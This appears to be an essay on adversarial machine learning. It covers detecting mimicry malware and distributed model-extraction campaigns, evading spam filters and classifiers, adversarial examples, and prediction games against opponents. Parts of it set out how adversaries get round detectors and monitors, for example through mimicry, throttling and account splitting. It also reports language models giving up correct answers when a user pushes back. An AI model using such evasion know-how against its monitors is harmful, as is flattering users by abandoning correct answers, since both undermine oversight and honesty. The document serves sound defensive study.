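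The number of events needed for a verdict of this kind is roughly

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q) / d²,

where q is the share of normal events that the detector flags, d is the difference between that share and the malware's, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the desired false alarm and detection rates. With Luo's measurements, a false alarm rate of one in a million and a detection rate of 90%, N is about 240. (An exact calculation would give a somewhat higher number.)

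If the detector needs about 240 events to identify the malware, this takes half an hour at one event every 7.5 seconds and ten days at one an hour. Slowing down delays the malware's task by the same factor, so if the task takes 1,000 events, the detector identifies the malware about a quarter of the way through at either speed. The malware escapes if it needs fewer than about 240 events, or if it reduces d by making its events look more normal. It can also escape if the detector restarts its count too often, for example because it evaluates each short period separately. Luo proposed a running count to prevent this but had not yet tested it.

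Padding the task with normal events helps the malware only slowly, because the surplus in standard deviations falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of events. To halve the surplus, the malware has to produce four times as many events, and a detector that monitors the overall level of activity may notice the increase.

Luo also ran variants of the malware against a detector that terminated any it caught. One of the eight variants in the fourth generation, with changes to both its timing and its installation method, survived all three ten-minute runs and completed its tasks. The study's headline detection rate of 93% comes from an earlier version of the malware.

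Luo admits that the neural network could not detect malware that matched normal behaviour in all eight properties, including timing. Even partial imitation seems to help. In data from a public security exercise, the detector flagged about 82% of attack events on the two machines in the first scenario, but only 42% and 23% on the two machines where the attackers behaved most like ordinary users. Part of that drop may have another cause, since the false alarm rate on uninvolved machines was also much lower that day, at about 5% instead of 24%.

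### What camouflage costs

In some cases the adversary can escape detection completely, but must work more slowly. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied people who collect an AI model's answers in bulk to train a copy of it. They spread their requests over many accounts so that no single account attracts attention. One company reported 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Khilar asked what a provider can learn from only when requests arrive and answers end, even if every question looks innocent.

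Suppose eight programs share forty accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request from another account. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one goes idle, another soon becomes active. If the accounts belonged to independent customers, the variance of the total number of requests in progress would equal the sum of the accounts' individual variances. If each program is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, the variance of the total is only about a fifth of that sum.

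A provider that has identified some of the accounts by other means can use such patterns to find the rest. Given a fifth of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of data, Khilar's method ranked a random remaining member above a random outsider 92 to 100% of the time across four common ways of sharing accounts.

Random pauses are an ineffective disguise when the programs rotate through the accounts in a fixed order. Pauses of up to 15 seconds reduced each program's throughput by 72%, and the rotation was still easy to detect. Running three times as many programs recovered the lost throughput but did not hide the pattern either.

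Giving each program its own account does work, because the accounts then look like steady, independent users, as do honest customers running automated jobs. Khilar proved that no timing test can tell the two apart better than chance. If the provider's limits on each account are generous, this disguise doesn't slow the adversary down. When the limits were tight and the adversary could run only a few programs at once, these evaders kept 55 to 61% of their throughput. At that rate, a collection that would have taken 30 days takes 49 to 55.

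Using fewer accounts also concentrates the questions, which helps a provider that examines their content. If each question adds a little evidence, the evidence against an account, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of questions. Suppose one question shifts the provider's measure by 0.1 standard deviations and the alarm threshold is 4. An account can then ask 1,600 questions before it is likely to be noticed, so 16 million questions require 10,000 accounts. An adversary who can run only 1,000 programs at once has to switch accounts at least 9,000 times, and every switch leaves a small trace in the timing. An adversary who can run 10,000 at once never has to switch, and some proxy networks have reportedly managed more than 20,000 accounts simultaneously.

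### When slowing the adversary is enough

A detector that the adversary always evades can still be useful if evading it reduces the harm. An adversary slowed to 55 to 61% of normal throughput pays 1.6 to 1.8 times as much per answer if its expenses depend on time. The added cost may end a campaign with a thin profit margin, and the delay may make a copied model out of date before it is finished. Neither makes much difference to a well-funded adversary with no deadline.

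The same reasoning applies to intruders. If a company replaces its passwords every month, an intruder who needs two months to avoid suspicion may lose access before finishing. Speed matters little for an attack that needs only a few actions, such as deleting a database, and the estimate of 240 events gives no protection against such an attack either.

The defender's measures can also affect honest customers. Tight limits on accounts slow down those with large workloads, and Khilar's timing test gave a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts the same classification as an extraction campaign. Timing shows that accounts share software but not why, so Khilar recommends using it mainly to extend alarms already supported by other evidence.

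### More channels and more false alarms

Imitation is rarely complete, so a detector can improve by measuring something the adversary has neglected to imitate. But each added measurement also flags some normal activity. Luo measured both effects by switching off parts of the detector.

| Checks in use | Malware events flagged | Normal events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network only | 0.4% | 2.4% |
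| Timing only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| All except known attack patterns | 90.1% | 11.7% |
| All | 93.0% | 24.7% |

Adding the check for known attack patterns caught another 2.9% of malware events but more than doubled the false alarm rate. Luo's headline false alarm rate of 3.84% is much lower, but it comes from a separate measurement on newly calibrated machines. Luo nevertheless recommends combining checks, because malware that passed the timing check left traces that the neural network could count.

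How the detector combines its channels matters as much as how many it has. Suppose ten independent channels each follow a bell curve, and the adversary's activity shifts every one of them by one standard deviation. If the detector raises an alarm whenever any single channel crosses its threshold, each channel can have a false alarm rate of only 0.01% to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. The detector then catches about 3% of the activity. If the detector instead adds up the ten measurements, the total shifts by √10, or about 3.2, of its own standard deviations, and the detector catches about 53% of the activity at the same overall false alarm rate.

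Adding up the measurements from several channels lets one exceptionally innocent measurement cancel several suspicious ones, as in Graham's spam filter. A rule that raises an alarm when any single channel crosses its threshold, like IDSMorph's, prevents this, but it misses an adversary who stays slightly below every threshold. A detector can use both rules if it divides its permitted false alarms between them.

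The attacker can also learn to imitate a new signal that the defender starts monitoring. Bunzel and Siwakoti added two detectors that watched only packet timing, the one group of features the attack altered. The detectors caught 99.7% and 98.6% of the altered traffic with almost no false alarms. But the researchers assumed that the attacker did not know about the detectors, and they acknowledge that an attacker could evade both by changing other features instead. Even when the attacker did not adapt, the first detector caught only about a quarter of the altered port scans and service scans on one device, a smart light bulb.

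In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) required the attacker to evade both a malware classifier and a monitor that raises an alarm if the distribution of the classifier's scores over many files changes. When changes to each feature were kept very small, the monitor did not detect even an ordinary attack that was not designed to evade it. However, that attack can have moved at most 1.8% of the malware across the classifier's threshold, because the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after the attack was 1.8 percentage points. Larger changes let more malware through, but they also shifted the scores more.

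Attempts to evade the monitor could also make detection more likely. A penalty on the overall size of the changes reduced the gap to 1.2 points. A second penalty was meant to keep the altered files statistically similar to the original malware as a group, but it increased the gap to as much as 8.7 points and set off the alarm. This second penalty compared the files' features, while the monitor compared the classifier's scores.

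## Why training for accuracy produces rules that can be gamed

Mimicry is easy when a classifier relies on features that the adversary can change with little effort, and training for accuracy does nothing to avoid such features. Accuracy is an average over a fixed distribution, so training weights a feature by how well it predicted the class in past data, regardless of how hard it is to fake.

Average accuracy also hides rare mistakes. If a filter wrongly passes an odd kind of message that made up one in 100,000 of its training examples, correcting the mistake would raise its accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. A spammer who discovers the mistake can then send only that kind of message.

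### A feature that predicts well and costs nothing to fake

Suppose an online marketplace has equal numbers of honest and fraudulent sellers and wants to tell them apart. Feature A, a long record of verified sales, is correct 80% of the time and hard to fake. Feature B, the wording of the seller's profile, is correct 95% of the time and free to fake.

The most accurate rule on past data follows B alone. Even if the two features err independently, A never changes a decision, because its weight, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4, is smaller than B's, ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9.

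Once all the fraudsters copy the wording of honest profiles, the rule passes them all. It still classifies 95% of honest sellers correctly, so its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 47.5%, slightly worse than flipping a coin. A rule that used only A would still be 80% accurate.

If only a share s of the fraudsters fakes B, the accuracy of the rule that follows B is 95% − 47.5% × s, so A becomes the better choice once about 32% of them do it. The marketplace cannot predict s from past data, because fraudsters had no reason to fake B before the marketplace began to use it. Retraining afterwards raises accuracy only to about 80.5%, because by then almost everyone looks honest when judged by B.

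### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game in which every change to a message costs the sender something and every delivered spam earns the sender something. The sender looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message's score below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if delivery is worth more than the changes cost.

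The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The sender gained 20 points for each delivered spam and lost one for each added word, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spams before the sender changed anything, and all 481 afterwards. When the sender could only replace words with synonyms, which roughly preserved the sales pitch, the filter still missed 408.

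Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this behaviour. For each incoming message, it estimates the total probability of all the spams that a rational sender would have turned into that message. This filter missed only 93 of the spams with added words and raised no false alarms, while naive Bayes raised two. The new filter missed 164 spams when senders used synonyms.

The result depends on generous assumptions. The filter was given the sender's exact costs and strategy, and the sender believed that the filter was an ordinary one. The filter's formula classifies a spam message as innocent if the sender could have disguised it at little cost but sent it unchanged, because a rational sender would have disguised it. A spammer who knew about the new filter could get such messages through by sending them undisguised.

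### A sender who has to learn the filter

Real senders do not know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how well a sender can evade a filter using one blocked message, one message that gets through and the ability to send test messages. They considered linear classifiers, which, like naive Bayes, add up a weight for each feature, and required that the number of tests stay manageable as the number of features grows.

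If the sender can adjust the features continuously, it can get as close as it likes to the disguise that takes the least effort. That disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to effort per unit of change. Suppose the sender has to lower its score by 6. With a feature that has a weight of 3 and takes 1 unit of effort per unit of change, this takes 2 units of effort. With a feature that has a weight of 1 and takes 5 units of effort per unit of change, it takes 30. Training for accuracy sets the weights without regard to effort, so it can easily give a large weight to a feature that takes little effort to change.

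Words are either present or absent, which makes the sender's problem harder. Lowd and Meek proved that even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so it probably takes impractically long in the worst case. But the sender does not need to know this. If all word changes count equally, the sender can start with a message that gets through and make it more like the original spam, undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with one, as long as the message still gets through. This always produces a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changed words.

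In tests on filters trained with Hotmail data, the typical disguise changed 14% more words than the minimum needed for naive Bayes and 17% more for maximum entropy, and none changed over 50% more. The median disguise changed 23 words for naive Bayes, after 261,000 test messages, and 10 for maximum entropy, after 119,000. When the sender tried only 1,000 common words, the medians rose to 34 and 12 words, but the number of test messages fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the search failed to start.

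As in the experiments with good words, the more accurate maximum entropy filter was easier to evade, because of how it weighted words. Its most innocent word supplied 63% of the change in score that a typical blocked spam needed, compared with 13% for the most innocent word in naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, senders had to add 60 to 100% more words to evade it. They thought that an even stronger penalty might make evasion harder still, but would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

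### Many small changes at once

Sometimes an adversary can change every feature, but only slightly. For example, a linear classifier might give each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image a weight of +1 or −1, and the adversary might change every pixel by 0.01. If it matches the sign of each change to the sign of that pixel's weight, the changes add up and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If it picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

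With d features, a change chosen for maximum effect moves a linear score about √d times as far as a typical random change of the same length. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 features tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest chosen change that fooled it. The factor is lower than √2,500 = 50 because the calculation counted noise as too large once it caused an error 1% of the time, which happens well before a typical random change reaches the decision threshold. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the square-root rule to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently.

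Tests with random noise are therefore poor evidence of how a classifier handles chosen noise of the same size. If the image above scores 10 points over the threshold, a random change would have to lower the score by ten standard deviations to alter the decision. A tester could try a billion random changes without seeing an error, while an adversary could cause one with only a tenth of the permitted change.

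### What errors in random noise reveal

Noise tests are more informative when the noise is strong enough to cause some errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used these errors to estimate how close the nearest chosen error is. (An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier err.) For a linear classifier, the distance is exactly

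d = z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, and z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.5 away from the original. One error in 100 at a distance of 5.5 thus implies an error about 24 times closer.

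Moving the nearest error further away requires a very low error rate on noisy inputs. To move it from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5, the classifier could misclassify only about three in every 10 million noisy copies.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several image networks came close to the linear prediction for most pictures. They also applied a theorem that holds for any classifier, linear or not. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the evidence for clean pictures comes from the measurements on image networks.

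A network that resists small chosen changes to its inputs does not always handle random noise better. One network for handwritten digits learned to resist such changes through adversarial training, in which the training program keeps altering the examples to mislead the network, but its handling of random noise did not improve. Noise tests can still expose a false defence. Several published defences had only made it harder for standard attack programs to find errors, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tried improved performance in noise.

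Chosen errors differ from the ordinary errors that an accuracy test counts. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, the network's ordinary errors were near that boundary, on pictures that people also found difficult. Chosen errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only pictures that the task could produce, 90% of the chosen errors disappeared. Most of them had been in places that the training data never reach, where a mistake does not reduce accuracy.

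### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the errors an adversary can cause come from patterns that really do predict the class but that a small change to the input can reverse. If y is the true class, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the value of a feature on input x, then the feature's usefulness is the average of y × f(x). Ordinary training rewards usefulness but not robust usefulness, which is the same average after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each input.

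In the marketplace example, with honest sellers labeled +1, feature B has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and feature A has 0.6. After every fraudster fakes B, its usefulness drops to −0.05, while A's stays at 0.6.

To show that image networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures slightly so that a standard network mistook them for another class, then labelled each picture with that class. A picture that looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

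When the researchers picked the wrong classes at random, the new network got 63.3% of the normal pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they always replaced each class with the same wrong one, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to classify normal pictures. This also explains why an image altered to fool one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features.

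The experiments prove that such features exist, but not that they cause every error an attacker chooses, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many fragile features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, and not oddities of how the data was collected. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned how useful these features are. It argued that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

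More recent work has measured how often attacks use fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and tested the altered pictures on four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. If an altered picture also swayed the others, the attack had probably used a pattern in the data. If it hardly affected them, the attack had exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which the researchers called an adversarial bug. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where 8/255 means each pixel changes by at most eight brightness levels.

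| Largest change per pixel | Standard network correct | Share of successful attacks that were bugs | Adversarially trained network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | – | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 40% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 15% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% |

When the attack program was limited to a change of 1/255, bugs accounted for 64% of its successful attacks on the standard network. When it could change more, it relied almost entirely on fragile features. All these shares depend on how one distinguishes bugs from fragile features, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between them. A training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights cut the share of bugs at 1/255 to 28%, but left the fragile features as easy to manipulate as before.

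Crawford and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiments, and networks trained on mislabelled pictures again learned to classify normal ones. With randomly picked wrong classes, the network got 62.0% right, close to the original result. In the stricter version it got 33.4%, about ten percentage points less than in the original but still well above guessing. The repetition gave weaker support to a related claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training produces a fairly robust network if the pictures contain only robust features. Such a network got 42.2% right under changes of 3/255 but only 2.0% under changes of 8/255, because it had picked up fragile features again.

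Crawford and colleagues used a common type of network to study what causes the errors, not to get the highest possible score, so the 61.6% in the table is not a record. Even so, the best-defended network in their study got nearly two in five pictures wrong under changes that most people would barely notice.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The adversarially trained network was about six percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a loss is sometimes unavoidable, using an example much like the marketplace. In their example, one strong feature predicts the class correctly 95% of the time, and the adversary cannot effectively change it. Many weak features each predict the class only slightly better than chance.

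Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign identifies the correct class 99.9% of the time. An adversary can shift every feature by 0.06 toward the other class, which is only 6% of a feature's standard deviation. The sign of the mean then indicates the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

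No classifier can be very accurate on this data and also withstand the attack. In ordinary data, the strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of that 5%. The attack makes the weak features conflict with the strong one in the other 95% of cases, where the strong feature is right. These cases are indistinguishable from the original 5%, so the classifier follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. Lowering its ordinary accuracy to 96% raises the limit to 76%.

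*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objected that the altered inputs in this construction are not proper adversarial examples. In ordinary data, inputs with those feature values usually do belong to the other class, so the classifier's answer is reasonable. This is a fair objection to calling the answer a mistake, but a marketplace still needs to catch fraudsters whose profiles look honest.

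Another objection is that real image classes do not overlap in this way. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attacks change no pixel by more than 0.031. In all four image collections they examined, the separation was at least three times the usual attack size, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy pictures. They proved that when classes are separated like this, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and robust.

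Building that classifier requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, which a finite training set can't provide. The proof therefore shows that a good rule exists, but not that anyone can learn it. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on the training methods, since robust networks did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap.

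The objection is convincing for images and small changes, but it doesn't apply to features that an adversary can fake completely. If fraudsters can copy an honest profile word for word, they can match honest sellers exactly on feature B, and using B less reduces accuracy on sellers who don't fake it.

Rules can also be easy to game when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Ilyas and colleagues described data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. Many rules are equally accurate on such data, and training for accuracy does not favor the robust one.

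Accuracy is a poor guide to robustness in language models too. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested whether models keep their correct answers when a user suggests a wrong one. SmolLM3-3B, a small model, answered 68.5% of questions correctly but changed every correct answer after a wrong suggestion. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 95.3% accurate and resisted 95.3% of wrong suggestions. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less accurate than SmolLM3-3B, at 67.7%, but scored 58.1% on a measure of accuracy under pressure, compared with zero for SmolLM3-3B. A wrong suggestion is much cruder than a calculated change to an image, but an ordinary accuracy test would also have missed this difference between Llama 4 Maverick and SmolLM3-3B.

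### Is every imperfect classifier exploitable?

A common argument holds that any classifier with errors is open to attack. *The Goodhart Game* (John_Maxwell, 2019) gives a version in which a classifier is right 99% of the time, and an attacker has another model that is right 99.9% of the time and errs independently. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree. If there are only two classes, exactly one model is wrong on each of these inputs. The classifier alone is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1% of inputs, and the attacker's model alone is wrong on 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1%. The models therefore disagree on about one input in 91, and about 10 in 11 of those disagreements are the classifier's errors.

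The argument holds even if the models' errors are not independent, because shared errors cause no disagreement, and excluding them makes the weaker model's share of the remaining errors even larger. It does require that the attacker have a better model and that both error rates hold for the inputs the attacker searches. They may not hold for inputs unlike the ones used to measure them.

Many attackers don't need a better model because they already know the right answer. A spammer knows that the message is spam, so if a copy gets through, the filter has made an error. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, note that research on evasion generally assumes this knowledge, though someone who intercepts and alters other people's data may not have it.

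An attacker who finds one mistake can often repeat it. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives the example of a classifier that never changes and has a 2% error rate. An attacker who submits ordinary inputs at random needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake. Repeating it for the rest of 10,000 attempts raises the error rate to 99.5%. To keep the error rate during this attack to 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. Adversarial training does not help, because the attacker doesn't alter the inputs.

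How much harm this does depends on what happens to attackers when they fail and which of the classifier's mistakes help them. Goodfellow contrasts a detector of fake images with a face recognition system at a guarded door. Someone who wants to damage a politician can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass. An intruder has to get the system to accept their own face and risks arrest at every attempt. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, few would try, unless they could buy the same system and test it at home.

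A commenter on John_Maxwell's essay objected that the argument proves too much. Suppose a cat detector's only fault is that it takes close-ups of the sun for cats. A perfect detector would disagree with it on those pictures, but they are very different from any picture an attacker would probably start with. John_Maxwell replied that they still count as adversarial examples if someone can find them deliberately. Both are right. The error exists, but it doesn't help an attacker who wants the detector to mistake a particular dog for a cat. Accuracy measures how common errors are in ordinary data, not how much an attacker has to change a useful starting input to reach one, or how hard that change is to make. A large change can also attract attention, and Miller and colleagues point out that stronger attacks may be easier to detect.

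In the marketplace, the rule that follows A has an error rate of 20%, compared with 5% for the rule that follows B before anyone fakes B. The rule that follows A is still harder to exploit, because a fraudster without a long record of verified sales cannot easily get one. A criminal group could instead recruit people who already have such a record, as one fraudster in five does in this example.

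## Predictors of sequences and opponents who react to them

An attacker who finds a mistake in a fixed classifier can repeat it until someone changes the rule. A defender can avoid this by updating the rule after every observation, but an opponent who knows how the updates work may be able to exploit them too. The simplest case is a predictor that guesses each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s before it appears.

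### The alternating sequence

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more frequent so far, and guesses 1 on ties. It guesses every symbol of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... wrong, even though a child could continue the pattern without a mistake. The counts start tied, so the predictor guesses 1 and a 0 appears. Now 0 is in the lead, so the predictor guesses 0 and a 1 appears, which restores the tie.

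The predictor is still sensible. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, proves that almost the same rule, which predicts 0 on ties, does as well in the long run as any computer program on independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If the coin lands on 1 in 70% of flips, the rule is wrong about 30% of the time, and no program can do better.

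Whether a sequence is predictable therefore depends on the predictor. A predictor that reverses every guess of the majority rule is always right about the alternating sequence, but always wrong about 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., which the majority rule predicts correctly every time.

### A bad sequence for every predictor

The same trick works against any deterministic program. An opponent can run the predictor on an empty record and write down the symbol it didn't guess, then run it on that one symbol and write down the opposite of its next guess, and so on. The predictor is wrong about every symbol of the resulting sequence. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this method, called a diagonal argument, to show that no program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can generate.

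The bad sequence is also hardly more complicated than the predictor, because the program that generates it is the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its guesses. Legg measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence or makes the predictions. A predictor 1,000 bits long must fail on some sequence that a program of little more than 1,000 bits can generate. A predictor that eventually gets every sequence of complexity up to n right must therefore be about n bits long. Simple predictors can still eventually predict some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 is right about a long random string followed by endless 0s once the random part ends.

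A predictor can limit the damage by guessing at random. If it only gives a probability for each symbol, the opponent's best strategy is to pick the less likely one, so the predictor is wrong at least half the time on average but not always. Leshem's version of the argument guarantees an error rate of at least a third on a sequence that another program predicts perfectly. The opponent in the proof computes the probabilities only to within a sixth, and the guaranteed error rate approaches a half as the calculations become more precise.

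Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid had made a related point about calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. Suppose an opponent controls the weather and makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, but never otherwise. The forecaster is then badly calibrated whatever method they use. A forecaster can avoid this by choosing forecasts partly at random, as long as the opponent has to choose the weather before the random choice is made.

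### Success here, failure there

Zhu and Kinzel (1998), in *Anti-Predictable Sequences*, found that if a predictor does better than chance on one sequence, it does worse than chance by the same margin on another sequence that is no more complex.

For example, on the repeating sequence 1, 1, 0, 1, the majority rule always guesses 1 and is right 75% of the time. We can find the counterpart by swapping the rounds in which the rule was right with those in which it was wrong, then working out which symbols would produce that result. This gives the repeating sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, on which the rule is right 25% of the time.

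This works for any deterministic predictor because each list of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one sequence. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten binary symbols, every such predictor gets one entirely right and one entirely wrong, and it averages five correct guesses across all of them. A predictor that does well in practice must therefore rely on an assumption, even if unstated, about which sequences are likely to occur. The weather does not react to forecasts, but an opponent who gains from a forecaster's mistakes has a reason to produce the sequences that the forecaster gets wrong.

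### A race to simulate the opponent

In the diagonal argument, only one side reacts to the other. *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (Hibbard, 2008) studies a game in which both do. In each round, an evader and a predictor each choose 0 or 1 based on the other's past choices. The predictor wins if the choices match; otherwise the evader wins.

Hibbard proved that a side with enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents wins every round after some point. The winning predictor runs every evader program up to a certain length, within a time limit, and discards any that would not have made the moves seen so far. It then predicts the next move of the first program left on its list. Each wrong program can cause only one wrong prediction, and only finitely many come before the right one. The winning evader simulates predictor programs in the same way and plays the opposite of the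 move it expects the predictor to guess.

Nobody could run this strategy in practice, because the number of programs doubles with every additional bit of length. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits. The proof still shows that a more complicated rule does not protect a player whose opponent has enough computing power to simulate that rule.

As in matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin in every round wins half the rounds on average. Pseudorandom choices offer the same protection only against an opponent who lacks the computing power to try every seed.

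Hibbard also ran the game with simple programs that recorded each other's behaviour in lookup tables. Both sides started with tables of the same size, and a player's table grew after each win and shrank after each loss. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually took all the table space and kept it. When Hibbard made random choices more frequent, neither side could take all the space. Hibbard saw the results as evidence that the race for computing power also occurs on a small scale, but reported no figures. The rules also favoured a takeover by one side, since each win made the next one easier.

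### Why copying can be easier than contradicting

*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) analyzes a similar game without limits on computing time. In this endless version of matching pennies, a pursuer tries to match an evader's choices. Each player picks a program at the start, possibly at random, and the program sees only which earlier rounds matched. A player's payoff is the share of rounds won in the long run.

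If both players must use programs that always finish their calculations, the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither player would want to change. Suppose the evader picks a program at random. There are infinitely many programs, but some finite list contains the evader's choice with at least 99% probability. If that list has 1,000 programs, a pursuer who knows it can copy the first program until the pursuer loses a round, then copy the second, and so on. With at least 99% probability, the pursuer loses at most 999 rounds and wins the rest.

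The evader can do the same to any pursuer by reversing the copied choices. Each player can therefore win almost every round once it knows how the other picks a program. In an equilibrium both would have to do this, which is impossible. Fresh coin flips would solve the problem, but no program can produce them, and a player can't choose with equal probability from an infinite list of programs.

The pursuer has the advantage if programs may also run forever, with an unfinished calculation counting as a 0. It goes through a list of all programs, simulating the next one each time it loses a round. If the simulated program never finishes, neither does the pursuer, so both choices count as 0 and match. The pursuer therefore loses only a finite number of rounds against any evader. An evader can't use the same strategy because it would have to answer 1 whenever the simulated program never finishes,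 and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always recognize this.

Hibbard's version with time limits is more realistic, because no real player can wait forever for the other's move. Brand and Dowe trace the game to the philosopher Michael Scriven, who used it to argue that human beings are inherently unpredictable. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied with an argument that implicitly depends on Turing's result.

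### Weighing many rules

A predictor cannot do well on every sequence, but it can do almost as well as the best of many rules, whatever the sequence. Hibbard's predictor discards a program after one mistake, which works only if some program on the list is perfect. A more forgiving method keeps all N rules and gives each one the weight

e^(−η × mistakes so far),

where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. The predictor then guesses 1 with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by rules that predict 1.

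The usual measure of success is regret, the number of mistakes the predictor makes beyond those of the best rule in the set, judged afterwards. A bound on it follows from tracking the total weight, which starts at N. Let p be the share of the weight on rules that are wrong in a given round, which is also the predictor's chance of being wrong. The method multiplies the weight of those rules by e^(−η), so the total changes by a factor of

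1 − p(1 − e^(−η)) ≤ e^(−ηp + η²/8).

If the predictor expects to make L mistakes in n rounds, the total weight at the end is at most N × e^(−ηL + η²n/8). But the total is also at least the weight of the best rule, e^(−ηM), where M is that rule's number of mistakes. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − M ≤ ln N / η + ηn / 8.

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the predictor is slow to drop bad rules. A high one makes the second term large because the predictor overreacts to recent results. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / n), which limits the expected regret to

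√(n ln N / 2).

For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.06, so each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 6%, and the expected regret is at most 152 mistakes.

| Rounds | 2 rules | 100 rules | 1,000,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 152 | 263 |
| 1,000,000 | 589 | 1,517 | 2,628 |

As the number of rounds grows, the regret per round falls towards zero. The bound grows slowly as rules are added, and going from 100 rules to a million less than doubles it.

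This result depends on random guessing. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows why deterministic predictors fail. An opponent can make one wrong in all 10,000 rounds, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" must be right in at least 5,000 of them. The predictor's regret is therefore at least 5,000, compared with at most 59 for the weighting method with the same two rules.

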